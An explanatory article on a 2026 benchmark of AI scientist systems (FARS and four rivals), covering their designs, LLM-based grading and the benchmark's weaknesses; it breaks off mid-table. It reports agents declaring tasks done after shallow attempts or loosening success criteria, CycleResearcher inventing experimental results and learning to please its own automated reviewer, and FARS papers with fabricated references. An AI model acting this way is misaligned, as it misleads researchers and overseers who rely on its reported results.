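# The 2026 benchmark of AI scientist systems in which FARS scored twice as high as its rivals

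## What did the benchmark claim, and what is an AI scientist?

In a preprint dated 3 August 2026, Vaibhava Lakshmi Ravideshik and Mayank Kejriwal compared five AI scientists, which are computer systems that write research papers with little or no human help. (A preprint is a paper posted online, usually before a journal or conference has reviewed it.) Ravideshik and Kejriwal took 15 research proposals written by one of the systems, FARS (Fully Automated Research System), and ran the other four systems on them. The four were The AI Scientist v1 and v2, both from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, CycleResearcher, and Data-to-Paper. They produced 60 new papers to compare with the 15 that FARS had already produced.

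Three language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then graded the papers on a scale from 1 to 5. FARS papers averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, depending on which model did the grading. The other systems averaged between 1.00 and 1.87, according to the benchmark paper's abstract. Two of the graders, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, gave FARS more than twice the average of the next-best system, and the claim that FARS is "twice as good" is based on their scores. The third, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, gave FARS a much smaller lead. No system averaged as high as 3, the middle of the scale, so FARS papers could be the best in the benchmark and still be rather poor.

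Ravideshik and Kejriwal also present their work as the first quantitative benchmark for AI scientists. That claim is hard to defend, because *MLReplicate* (2026) had already covered six systems in May 2026, including three of the four rivals in the August comparison. It submitted 37 machine-written papers to three automated reviewers, and human experts then assessed the work. Agent Laboratory, which the August benchmark did not include, did best with five acceptances, while The AI Scientist v2 had none. No system averaged above 2 out of 4 on the dimensions the reviewers graded. The August preprint did add FARS, and it gave every system the same proposals to work from.

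### Who made the claim

Ravideshik and Kejriwal describe the maker of FARS, Analemma, as a "commercial" company. GMT8 Press' *Fudan MOSS team core members release a brand new multi-agent system* (2026) reports that core members of the team behind MOSS, a language model from Fudan University, founded Analemma in March 2025 under the Chinese name Shanghai Rixingji Intelligent Technology, and that the company released FARS on 12 February 2026. Although the system is commercially owned, its papers are not behind a paywall. Analemma ran FARS in public and published its proposals, which gave outsiders 15 of them to test.

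The benchmark's two authors both give their affiliation as GRAIL, a start-up with an AI editor for scientific papers, and neither is on Analemma's staff. New India Abroad's *Mayank Kejriwal* lists Kejriwal as GRAIL's chief executive and a research associate professor at the University of Southern California. Gruet's *The End of Academic Writer's Block?* recounts that Kejriwal and a doctoral student launched the editor on 27 January 2026, promising it would turn rough notes, spreadsheets and voice recordings into a submission-ready paper in under an hour. Kejriwal first put in $15,000 to $20,000 of his own money and later secured backing from Gutter Capital, a start-up accelerator.

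No tie between GRAIL and Analemma has come to light. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Analemma's account of its system, names six authors and several dozen outside reviewers, and neither Ravideshik nor Kejriwal is among them. Gruet and GRAIL's *Special announcement* don't mention Analemma either, but this is much weaker evidence, since both describe a launch that took place before FARS was public.

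GRAIL has a stake in the subject. Kejriwal told Gruet that he planned to launch an "autonomous scientist" by the summer of 2026, an agent that would run computational experiments and, if the user liked the results, write the paper. GRAIL therefore has little reason to flatter FARS, which would be a competitor, but more reason to want readers to take AI-written papers seriously and accept language models as judges of them. GRAIL's own product was not one of the five systems, so the company was at least not grading its own work.

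### From an idea to a paper

An AI scientist is software that does research itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) separates models that find patterns in scientific data, which researchers have used for decades, from assistants that help a scientist survey the literature, design an experiment or analyse results. AI scientists are a third, less mature group. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes one such system, The AI Scientist, which creates research ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data, writes the whole manuscript and then reviews its own work.

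One of the benchmark's 15 proposals, for example, concerns web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on websites. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded, but the judge may accept the agent's stated reasoning even when the evidence contradicts it. The proposal is to run the same judge twice, once with the agent's reasoning included and once with only the evidence, and to send cases where the verdicts differ to a stricter check.

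A plan for this study has to specify which recorded runs to use, what to compare the method with, and what result would count as success. The system then writes and runs the code, fixes it when it crashes, and collects the results. Finally, it writes the paper, including the account of earlier work, the method, the tables and the references. A mistake at any step can end up in the paper. For instance, the code may run without errors but fail to test the idea, and a reader who has only the paper may never notice. A study's artifacts (its code, logs and raw results) are therefore important for checking it.

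A language model, called the underlying model here, does all the thinking, coding and writing. The rest of an AI scientist is more ordinary software that gives the model instructions for each step, lets it search for papers and run programs, stores its output and controls when it moves on. Tang and colleagues observe that current models tend to attempt a long task in a single pass and often mark it complete after a shallow attempt, so FARS divides each project into four stages with checks on the output.

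The quality of an AI scientist's paper depends on both the system's design and its underlying model. A well-designed system with a weak model may lose to a crude one with a strong model, and the grades will not show whether the design or the model made the difference. Anyone comparing AI scientists has to use the same model in each system or say that they are comparing combinations of system and model.

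FARS does research on AI itself. One reason, according to Tang and colleagues, is that researchers can turn many ideas in the field into code and test them on shared benchmarks. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, uses the term "AI scientist" more broadly, for reasoning systems coupled to automated laboratories, where the machine also carries out physical experiments and uses the results to form its next hypothesis. The August benchmark covers only systems that produce papers from computation.

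### How reviewers grade a paper

Scientists judge one another's papers by peer review. At a machine-learning conference, the organisers send each submission to several researchers who know the area. Each reviewer independently writes comments and gives an overall rating, usually along with scores for qualities such as soundness, presentation and contribution. Reviewers may also state how confident they are. A senior committee member then weighs the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper. Ravideshik and Kejriwal borrowed this format and asked for grades on originality, rigour, clarity and significance.

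Some venues accept papers more readily than others. The best-known success of an AI scientist so far in ordinary peer review is a manuscript by The AI Scientist that passed the first round at a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a major machine-learning conference. Clune gives that workshop's acceptance rate as 70 percent. In the *Nature* version of the same study, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the bar for workshops "substantially lower but still non-trivial".

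Reviewers also often disagree about the same paper. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 Pro with paid experts on papers in economics and social science, and treats the experts' ratings as a high-quality but noisy signal. Agreement with one human reviewer is therefore a poor test of an automated reviewer, and a fair study needs several opinions on each paper.

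An LLM reviewer is a large language model instructed to review papers. It receives the paper and the grading criteria, and it returns scores and comments. Its appeal is low cost and speed. Ravideshik and Kejriwal found that CycleResearcher takes about ten minutes to write a paper, so it could in theory write 144 in a day. Human reviewing is much slower. When Analemma asked volunteers to review the 166 papers from FARS's first public run, they produced 282 reviews between 21 March and 12 April 2026, and 26 of the papers received none. A benchmark with dozens of papers and several graders for each is therefore much easier to run with language models than with people.

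Sakana AI launched the first version of The AI Scientist in 2024 with an automated reviewer that it described as having "near-human accuracy", and used the reviewer's feedback to improve the papers. In *ScientistTwo*, Pfister (2026) reports that papers by the system of that name received higher average ratings from automated reviewers than papers by humans did. ScientistTwo also revises its findings using feedback from simulated reviewers before it finishes a paper. Such systems may score well with another automated reviewer partly because their papers were revised to satisfy reviewers of that type, though it is difficult to say how much this raises their scores.

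Tang and colleagues acknowledge that language models grade cheaply but warn that they may miss weaknesses specific to a field. Klotzbücher and colleagues found that researchers and commercial services were already using such tools, though there was little evidence on how reliable they were. Their use is spreading because peer review is overloaded, and AI scientists that write a paper in minutes will add to the load.

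### Why there is no simple test

Unlike a mathematics exam, new research has no answer key, because nobody knows the result beforehand. The question itself may also turn out to be dull. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, counts the lack of reliable ground truth among the main obstacles to testing scientific AI.

The obvious way around this is to ask a system to rediscover something that scientists have already published. But the underlying model may have seen the answer in its training data, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from recall. *Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities* calls it "notoriously difficult" to benchmark novel ideas, and raises the same objection to tests with targets from the past. Tests are also hard to repeat, because a system that searches the literature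 will find different papers in August than it found in February. Abram lists this problem too.

In biology or chemistry, laboratory experiments can settle some questions about an AI scientist's work. Scripps AI Enablement's *How autonomous AI scientists are evaluated* ranks laboratory confirmation as the strongest evidence available, and its examples include experiments that confirmed proposals by the system Robin. For a machine-learning paper, the nearest equivalent is rerunning the code. This can show that a reported number is real, but the field relies on reviewers to judge whether the number was worth having.

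An evaluation also depends on which papers the reviewers see. If a developer shows only the best three of a hundred papers its system wrote, readers learn what the system can do at its best but almost nothing about its typical work. Tang and colleagues complain that most evidence on AI scientists still comes from selected examples, topics framed by people, or a few predefined tasks. They have an interest in saying so, since Analemma's selling point was that it kept FARS's weak papers and negative results public alongside the good ones, but the complaint is still fair. After Sakana AI announced that it had automated the entire research process, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, 2025), an outside evaluation, found several critical shortcomings in the system.

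Ravideshik and Kejriwal's attempt at an outside comparison on common proposals was sensible, but the average scores don't settle how much their result is worth. The scale starts at 1, and the weaker system scored at or near that, so it is unclear whether a doubled score means "twice as good". It also matters whether the rivals had as much computing time as FARS and underlying models as strong. All five systems worked from proposals that FARS had written for itself, which may have favoured it, and the comparison used only 15 of its 166 papers, so the result also depends on how the authors picked them. Human experts with access to the code and logs might have ranked the papers differently from the three language models that graded them, and FARS might not keep its lead against systems newer than the four it beat.

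## How does FARS produce a paper?

FARS takes each project through four stages, called Ideation, Planning, Experiment and Writing, and produces a short paper that tests a single hypothesis. Tang and colleagues chose this format over polished, full-length conference papers, and they accept a negative result as a proper finding if the experiment clearly tested the hypothesis and the paper states its limitations. There is a good case for reporting negative results, because researchers often leave failed ideas unrecorded, as GMT8 Press noted at the launch of FARS, and others may then waste time on them. The format also makes the task easier, since a paper with one claim needs fewer experiments.

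Project FA0328 shows how the stages work. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents the result. FARS itself did the research and wrote most of the text. The project concerns the tendency of language models to overlook documents in the middle when they read many at once. An existing method, Attention Sorting, measures how much weight (or "attention") the model gives each document as it begins its answer. It then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where some models make better use of them. Five rounds of sorting can improve the answers considerably, but take much longer than one.

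The hypothesis was that the extra rounds are necessary mainly because a document's position distorts its score. FARS proposed to estimate and remove this distortion. If a document at position *p* receives attention *a*, and irrelevant documents at that position typically receive *b(p)*, the corrected score is *a* − *b(p)* or, in another version, *a* / *b(p)*. One round of sorting should then work as well as five.

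FARS's experiments went against the hypothesis. FA0328 is still a flattering example of the system's work, because it is one of only three papers Analemma chose to submit to a preprint server, and human reviewers rated it above the FARS average. It was not among the 15 projects in the August benchmark.

### Ideation

Four agents work on the idea, each a language model with instructions and tools for a particular job. The Lead Agent searches open-access papers and public code, looks for gaps in the research and writes the proposal. It keeps what it finds in three layers: the raw text, summaries, and a survey of the whole area. A Summarization Agent condenses the methods, results and limitations of each paper. A Peer Discussion Agent argues against candidate ideas so that the Lead Agent can drop the weak ones before writing them up. An Evaluation Agent then accepts the proposal, rejects it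 or returns it with comments.

Every idea has to fall within AI and machine learning, stay within a fixed computing budget and need no human annotation. FA0328 meets these conditions easily. Its test questions come from SynthWiki, an existing collection in which one document among many contains the answer. A program can mark each response by checking whether it contains the right words. A study of how people use AI would be much harder to do within these limits.

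Tang and colleagues describe the final evaluation as a quality gate that a proposal must pass before it goes any further. But if drafts keep failing, a "circuit breaker" picks the best one available so that the agents don't revise forever. Some of the finished papers may therefore have started from proposals that never passed the evaluation, and Tang and colleagues don't say how many.

### Planning

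A proposal sets out the motivation, method, related work, experiments and criteria for success. The planning agent reads it, looks at how similar studies set up their experiments, and turns it into a plan that software can read. This planning step is Analemma's main remedy for language models' tendency to rush through a long task and declare it finished.

Each item in the plan belongs to one of five categories and contains ordered steps with specific instructions. The finished FA0328 paper shows roughly what each category covers:

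| Category | Purpose | Equivalent in FA0328 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment configuration | Prepare the software, models and data | Two language models and the SynthWiki questions |
| Baseline experiments | Produce results for comparison | No sorting, one round, and five rounds |
| Main experiments | Test the proposed method | One round with corrected scores |
| Effectiveness evaluation | Decide whether the results justify going on | Whether the corrected round matches five ordinary ones |
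| Analysis experiments | Examine the result more closely | Accuracy after each of the five rounds |

Software then checks the plan's file format, required fields, category names and order. If a check fails, the planning agent receives specific feedback and tries again. Tang and colleagues conclude that the resulting plan is "both executable and faithful to the proposal's experimental logic". That seems too strong, because the checks they list can catch a missing baseline section but not a weak baseline or too few datasets.

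### Experiment

An agent that both runs an experiment and reports on it may add tests that nobody asked for, loosen the criteria for success, or announce a result before all the runs have finished. Tang and colleagues point out that these problems are hard to detect afterwards, so they use ordinary software to control the order of work. The software gives an agent one item of the plan at a time and keeps a summary of earlier results for the next agent.

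For each item, the experiment agent first looks at the available models, data and tools and writes a detailed execution plan. A separate review agent compares the plan with the original proposal and sends it back until it is satisfactory. The experiment agent runs the work only after the plan passes this review. It then assesses whether it has completed the item, and a fixed software check confirms that the expected output is there. FARS saves the results in a set location, where the agents in the Writing stage can find them.

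The software checks only that the results are complete, so it can pass numbers that came from the wrong test. The review agent is the main safeguard against this, but it examines the execution plan before the work starts. It might not detect code that later departs from the plan.

In FA0328, FARS tested two language models on 600 questions each, in three random samples of 200. The first model, a version of YaRN, was strongly biased towards documents near the end. It answered 47.17 percent of questions correctly after one ordinary round of sorting, 55.83 percent after one corrected round, and 70.67 percent after five ordinary rounds. The correction therefore closed only 37 percent of the gap between one ordinary round and five. The second model, a version of LLaMA 2, scored 94.83 percent after one round with or without the correction. It had little room to improve, since five rounds raised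 its score only to 95.50 percent.

FARS also made the well-known mistake of choosing the settings for its correction using the same questions on which it reported the results, which usually makes a method look better than it is. Tang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge this in the paper. The mistake does little damage to the conclusion here, because the correction fell well short of five rounds on YaRN even with that advantage. A more serious limitation is that the study used only one set of questions and two small models, both descended from LLaMA 2, which dates from 2023.

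After the main experiments, the effectiveness evaluation is supposed to stop FARS from spending more computing time on a claim that has failed. FARS keeps the negative result and can still write a paper about it. FA0328 includes an analysis despite its failed hypothesis, but the analysis may not have required new runs. It tracks LLaMA 2's accuracy over five rounds of ordinary sorting, and the baseline experiment had already produced an answer after every round.

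### The workspace, the skill library and the GPUs

The agents in all four stages pass on their work through a shared workspace, a set of files containing the proposal, plan, code, logs, results and manuscript. FARS saves a permanent version of the files after each experimental task, so after a crash the project keeps its finished results and can resume from the first unfinished task. The files also let outsiders see how FARS arrived at a paper. During the public run, FARS posted them to its own area on GitLab, a website for sharing code.

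The experiment agents also have a skill library covering 19 categories of machine-learning practice. According to Tang and colleagues, language models have learned the general ideas behind tools for training and evaluation but often use outdated commands or overlook common pitfalls. The library provides verified code examples and troubleshooting guides. An agent first gets only a list of categories, then reads short descriptions and opens the full guides that look relevant. This leaves more of the model's limited working space for the experiment.

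Machine-learning software is fiddly to set up, and Analemma did much of this work in advance. The agents start with the main packages installed. They cannot change these, but they can add others in a separate area. Shared storage holds copies of common datasets and models, so FARS does not have to download them for every project.

The experiments run on a cluster of 160 NVIDIA GPUs, the processors that most researchers use to train and run AI models. Agents request GPUs for each job, and the platform assigns them and takes them back when the job ends or fails. A separate service lets the agents call outside AI models during an experiment, for instance to generate data or grade answers. FARS is "fully automated" in that nobody intervenes in a project once it is under way, but it depends on a good deal of infrastructure that was in place beforehand.

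### Writing

FARS settles what it can claim before it drafts the paper. An Analysis Agent reviews the proposal, plan, results and related work and produces a blueprint. For each central claim, the blueprint lists the supporting experiments, the files they came from, the relevant literature and any figures or tables. This is meant to keep FARS from adding claims during drafting merely because they make the paper sound better.

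The Analysis Agent also makes the graphs by running plotting code on the saved results. For diagrams of a method, it writes a description for an image generator and revises the picture with feedback from a model that can interpret images. The Writing Agent then drafts the paper section by section. FARS also checks the references, figures and tables, compares the numbers with the original results, and looks for claims that go beyond the evidence.

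The paper FA0328 states that its experiments refute its hypothesis in the setting tested. It suggests that repeated sorting does more than correct for position, but adds that FARS did not measure what else it might do. That is a reasonable reading of the results. The checks don't always work so well, and human reviewers found invented references and results in some other FARS papers.

Tang, Hu and colleagues disclose that they reviewed the manuscript of FA0328 and made minor editorial changes. They also confirmed that the references were real and that the results came from code that had run. Analemma did a similar integrity review before submitting its three selected papers to the preprint server, and left their ideas, experiments and results unchanged. Papers did not have to be selected for the server to be included in the public collection of 166.

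### The first public run

According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026), an outside study of FARS's output, FARS began its first public run on 12 February 2026 and operated continuously for 417 hours. That is a little over 17 days, so the run would have ended around the beginning of March. Analemma streamed it publicly.

The company gave FARS nine starting topics. Four concerned the training and design of models:

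- training language models with rewards that a program can verify
- improving small language models after their initial training
- alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models
- continual learning, in which a model takes in new data without losing what it knew

The others were automated evaluation of advanced models, text generation by diffusion (a technique best known from image generators), memory for AI agents, extra computation when a model answers a question, and world models, which let an agent simulate its surroundings and plan.

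FARS was free to go beyond this list, and 94 of its 166 papers did, while the other 72 were on the original nine topics. Together, the papers cover 67 narrower topics. The two largest, with 13 papers each, were AI safety and alignment, which was not on the list, and training with verifiable rewards. Pal and Mueller mapped the first 103 papers by the similarity of their content and found that later papers increasingly filled areas with few earlier papers. FARS was therefore not just writing the same few papers again, although papers on new topics do not necessarily contain new ideas.

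Tang and colleagues put the total cost at about $186,000, including GPU fees and charges for language models. The models processed 21.6 billion tokens, the words and word fragments in their input and output. On average, each of the 166 papers cost about $1,120 and used 130 million tokens. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) puts the cost of the rival systems at between $9 and $26 a paper.

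The run produced a paper every two and a half hours on average. A single paper can take far longer, because FARS works on many projects at once and some experiments last for days. If all 160 GPUs were available throughout, the cluster provided about 400 GPU-hours per paper, equivalent to one GPU working for almost 17 days, though actual use may have been lower. Tang and colleagues don't report how much of the run's cost went to GPUs and how much to language models, or how much FARS cost to develop.

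The averages, including the $1,120, may also cover projects that FARS abandoned before they became papers. The number in FA0328 is far above 166, which suggests that FARS numbered many more projects than it completed. Tang and colleagues do not explain the gap.

### The undisclosed models and the company

Analemma has not disclosed FARS's underlying models. Tang and colleagues name only one model as part of the system, Google's Nano Banana Pro, which draws the diagrams. They also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to sort human reviewers' comments, but that was for their study of the finished papers. AI Agent Research Hub's *How Claude Code AI Agents Generated 100 Research Papers in 10 Days* describes FARS as built on AI agents including Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Analemma's paper does not confirm this. It cites Anthropic's engineering advice on long-running agents, but developers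 can follow that advice with any company's models.

Information about the company is also limited. Tianxiang Sun, one of its known figures, co-wrote Analemma's account of FARS, and AI Agent Research Hub names Sun as the team's leader. Sun received a doctorate in computer science from Fudan University in 2024 and worked on MOSS. On a personal homepage, Sun mentions leading a language-model team at a start-up but does not name the start-up.

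Neither Tang and colleagues nor GMT8 Press mentions investors, paying customers or prices, so it is unclear who paid for the run, or whether Analemma means to sell access to FARS, the research it produces, or something else. Tang and colleagues call the February run the "first public deployment", which suggests that the company has others in mind, but they do not describe a later version of the system.

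## What are the four systems that FARS was compared with?

All four rival systems are older than FARS. Their developers first described them between April 2024 and April 2025, at least ten months before FARS's public run, and designed them around the weaker language models of the time. They also do different jobs. Both versions of The AI Scientist run machine-learning experiments, Data-to-Paper analyses an existing dataset, and CycleResearcher writes papers around results that it makes up.

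### The AI Scientist v1

Sakana AI and its academic partners released the first version of The AI Scientist in August 2024. As Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The AI Scientist*, each run starts from a template, a small working experiment written by a person. One template trains a small language model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. A template also contains the skeleton of a paper and code for drawing graphs. The AI Scientist can change the code freely, but somebody has to write a new template before it can work on a new topic.

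The underlying model first lists ideas for changing the template. For each idea, it writes a plan for testing it and scores its interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and drops any idea that is too close to existing work.

Aider, a programming assistant that works with the underlying model, edits the template and runs up to five experiments. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and can try again up to four times. It takes notes after each experiment and uses the results to plan the next one. It then fills in the paper section by section from its notes and graphs, searches for work to cite, and cuts repetition. An automated reviewer grades the paper.

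Lu and colleagues tried three templates, which covered small diffusion models, small language models, and "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly learns to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. They asked four underlying models for about 50 ideas on each template. The papers cost roughly $10 to $15 each.

The number of finished papers depended heavily on the model. On the diffusion template, Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned 51 ideas into 38 papers, while GPT-4o produced 16. Lu and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's lower count to its trouble with LaTeX, the typesetting system that most machine-learning researchers use. But most of its losses on this template came earlier, when only 17 of the 41 ideas that had passed the novelty check got through the experiments. Of those 17, 16 became papers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal report that they also used GPT-4o in the August 2026 benchmark.

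Lu and colleagues examined one of the Claude papers. Its main results matched the experimental logs, but it cited only nine works and named the wrong type of GPU, as the system had no way of knowing which type was used. It also reported a "3.3% improvement" where the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. They put the system at about the level of a beginning researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it worked. Lu and colleagues developed the system and selected the paper themselves, so the typical paper may well have been worse.

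### The AI Scientist v2

Version 2 followed in April 2025 and needs no template. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), a person supplies a broad topic, and the system searches the literature while developing proposals about as detailed as a paper's abstract. It then writes its code from scratch. Where possible, it downloads its data from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models.

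The biggest change is to the experiments. In version 1, each experiment built on the one before, so a poor early choice could spoil the rest. Version 2 keeps a branching tree of attempts, and each attempt, or "node", holds a piece of code with its results and graphs. The tree grows as follows:

1. A language model writes a plan and the code for an experiment, and the system runs the code immediately.
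2. If the code crashes, the system saves the error message and marks the node as buggy.
3. If the code works, the system draws graphs and shows them to a vision model, which is a language model that can interpret images. Missing legends, unclear labels or misleading graphs also make a node buggy.
4. The system picks several nodes to extend at the same time. With a fixed probability it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it picks a working node that a language model considers promising and tries to improve it.

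This search has four stages: building a basic prototype, tuning settings, running the main experiments, and running ablations, which change or remove one part of a method to see how much it matters. After each stage, a language model chooses the best node to start the next stage from. Choosing the best of many attempts can favour lucky results, so the system also repeats the chosen experiments from different random starting points and reports the average and the spread, a sensible precaution that version 1 lacked.

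Version 2 uses the vision model again during the writing stage to check that captions match their figures and that no figure appears twice. It also drafts the whole paper in one go and then revises it, instead of building it up section by section.

Clune and seven co-authors report in the 2026 *Nature* paper that a complete run usually takes from several hours to more than 15. By then, the default setup used OpenAI's o3 to generate ideas and critique the code, and Claude Sonnet 4 to write the code. GPT-4o had a smaller role, mainly checking graphs and choosing which nodes to extend.

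### The workshop test and the *Nature* paper

Version 2 is best known for a test at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", welcomed negative results. With the organisers' permission, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by the system, and the workshop reviewed them along with 40 others. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written but not which ones.

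One of the three papers passed, with reviewer scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45 percent of submissions. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the paper, as agreed beforehand, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The workshop's acceptance rate was 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for the main conference.

People chose which papers to submit, so the result does not mean that a third of the system's papers are good enough for a workshop. The system generated around 40 ideas, and Yamada and colleagues picked three. They ran each idea several times and submitted the best paper from each, unedited. They compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready for review. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one passing paper, and left how often it would do so for later work. At a 70 percent acceptance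 rate, about two of three ordinary submissions would get in, so even these selected papers did no better than usual, although three papers are too few to prove much.

The successful paper tested whether penalising a neural network for large changes in its internal representation from one step to the next would help it combine familiar parts in new ways. The method did not help, and the reviewers liked the clear account of the failure. But when Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57 percent of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, so the network may have already seen many of the test questions. Neither of the two reviews they published mentions the problem, which is hard to spot without the code. Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper a borderline case for the workshop, but thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main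 conference.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal overstate this record. They write that "papers" by version 2 were accepted at "workshops", and conclude that the system's output is "competitive with professional researchers". One paper at one workshop, chosen by hand from a larger pool, is not enough to support that conclusion.

*Nature* published a paper on both versions in March 2026. The paper describes them as two modes of one system, "template-based" and "template-free", and adds experiments in which newer models and more computing power raised the automated reviewer's scores. Clune and his co-authors acknowledge that The AI Scientist cannot yet consistently meet workshop standards. Its common faults include undeveloped ideas, code that implements the idea incorrectly, and inaccurate citations.

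Sakana AI presents the *Nature* paper as the result of a year and a half of work on the same system. The code released with it is for versions 1 and 2. No third version came out with the paper, so the August benchmark did not overlook one.

### CycleResearcher

Unlike The AI Scientist, CycleResearcher is itself a language model, trained to write machine-learning papers. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes versions with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), all built on models that anyone can download.

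Weng and colleagues first trained CycleResearcher on 12,696 papers accepted by major conferences. The model learned to start with a list of references and their abstracts, then alternate between outlining a section and writing it. They trained a second model, CycleReviewer, on thousands of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and the human reviews of them.

Weng and colleagues then used CycleReviewer to improve CycleResearcher. CycleResearcher wrote three papers for each list of references, and CycleReviewer graded them. The researchers used the highest- and lowest-graded papers to train CycleResearcher to write papers more like the highest-graded one. They then repeated the process with new papers from the improved model.

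The method they used is called SimPO. For a paper *y*, it first calculates a score

*s*(*y*) = (*β* / |*y*|) × log *π*(*y*)

where *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model would write that paper from its list of references, |*y*| is the paper's length, and *β* is a constant. Dividing by the length puts long and short papers on a similar footing. Training then tries to minimise

−log *σ*(*s*(winner) − *s*(loser) − *γ*)

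where *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This quantity shrinks as the winner becomes more probable than the loser, and the constant *γ* demands a clear margin between them. Weng and colleagues added a second term that rewards the model for making the winner probable in its own right. Without that term, the text became repetitive and CycleReviewer accepted only 12 percent of the papers instead of 35 percent.

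Nothing in this process checks whether a paper is true. CycleResearcher describes an experiment and then invents the results instead of running it. Weng and colleagues required invented results to speed up training, and they note that the figures "do not represent real experimental data". In principle, they assign experiments to separate coding models, but they say that running real experiments is outside the scope of their work. They also warn at the start of their paper that they do not advocate using language models to write papers.

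The August benchmark's description of CycleResearcher leaves out the invented results, which are probably the most important fact about the system and help to explain how it could finish a paper in about ten minutes. Ravideshik and Kejriwal list GPT-4o as the underlying model for all four rivals, which is puzzling because Weng and colleagues trained their own model for CycleResearcher. Either Ravideshik and Kejriwal used GPT-4o to write the papers and did not test that model, or their list is wrong.

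They also misreport CycleResearcher's best-known result. Papers by its smallest model averaged 5.36 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 5.24 for preprints by people and 5.69 for accepted conference papers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal call this a 5-point scale, which is impossible because all three averages are above 5. Ten papers by The AI Scientist v1 averaged 4.31 on the same scale.

Even on the right scale, 5.36 is weak evidence that CycleResearcher writes as well as people do. Weng and colleagues had trained CycleResearcher to get high grades from CycleReviewer, the model that graded the papers, and the human authors had no such training. In another test, CycleResearcher wrote up to 100 papers for each task and kept the one that CycleReviewer graded highest. This raised the average grade to 7.02, far above that of the accepted papers, even though the results were still invented.

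Weng and colleagues also asked three human experts in language processing to grade papers by CycleResearcher and The AI Scientist under ICLR's guidelines. CycleResearcher averaged 4.8 and The AI Scientist 3.6, while papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 had averaged about 5.5. The CycleResearcher papers were the best of 100, and CycleReviewer gave papers chosen in the same way 7.02, more than two points above the experts' average. Three experts are not many, but a gap of that size suggests that CycleResearcher had learned to score well with CycleReviewer more than to write good papers. The experts did prefer its papers to those of The AI Scientist, even though The AI Scientist, unlike CycleResearcher, had run its experiments.

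### Data-to-Paper

Data-to-Paper is the oldest of the four. Roy Kishony's laboratory at the Technion, a university in Israel, described it in an April 2024 preprint, *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024). The medical journal *NEJM AI* published a peer-reviewed version that December (Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, 2024).

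The user provides a dataset and a description of it. The system then works through 17 steps. It explores the data, searches the literature, chooses a research goal and hypothesis, and plans how to test the hypothesis. Next, it writes and runs the code for the statistical analysis, turns the output into tables, and writes the paper section by section. If the user sets the research goal, the system skips the steps for choosing one. A run takes about an hour.

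Ordinary software checks the work at every step and sends errors back to the language model. It checks the code's structure before running it, catches errors during the run, blocks some common statistical mistakes, and confirms that the output files are complete. At some steps, a second language model also reviews the work. A person can add comments in "copilot" mode or let the system run by itself in "autopilot".

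The software's most distinctive feature is that it traces numbers. It gives every number in the analysis a label, and the language model must link each number in the results section to the right label. If the model needs to convert a number, for example from one unit to another, it must supply the formula, and the software does the arithmetic. If the model writes "[unknown]" because a value is missing, the software abandons the run. In the finished paper, a reader can click on a number and follow it back through the table and the output file to the lines of code that produced it.

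This is a strong defence against invented results, and on this point Data-to-Paper is the opposite of CycleResearcher. It can't detect whether the code performed the right analysis, though, so a number from a bad analysis will still be fully traceable.

Ifargan and colleagues tested the system on two simple datasets, a health survey with 253,680 responses and a record of Twitter interactions among members of the US Congress. It wrote five papers on each without human help, and eight of the ten had no major errors. Of the remaining two, one misinterpreted a sound analysis and one used a faulty analysis. The system did much worse with data on coronavirus infections among health workers, where it combined two files incorrectly or distorted the timing of events. About 15 short comments from a person were enough for it to produce a sound paper.

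They also asked it to reproduce two medical studies published after its language models' training data ended. For a study of newborn care, eight of ten runs reported the findings correctly. The other study compared several ways of predicting how deep a child's breathing tube should go. When Data-to-Paper had to make the full comparison, 90 percent of runs failed, but only 10 to 20 percent failed when it had fewer prediction models to build. The developers' main reliability figure, 80 to 90 percent, therefore applies only to simple tasks. These tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer model might do better.

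Data-to-Paper is also narrow by design. It tests hypotheses on existing data, cannot pursue follow-up questions, and produces text and tables but no graphs. Ifargan and colleagues admit that its papers are not very original, and they recommend it as an assistant for the more straightforward parts of research. It was not designed for tasks like the benchmark's web-agent proposal, which requires a new method and an experiment to test it. Work on its public code has slowed since the journal article appeared.

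### The systems side by side

None of the four systems normally starts from a finished research proposal like those FARS writes, so Ravideshik and Kejriwal had to convert the 15 proposals into a form each system could use. The table shows how each system works, according to its developers.

| System | Required input | Does it run experiments? | What it was built to produce |
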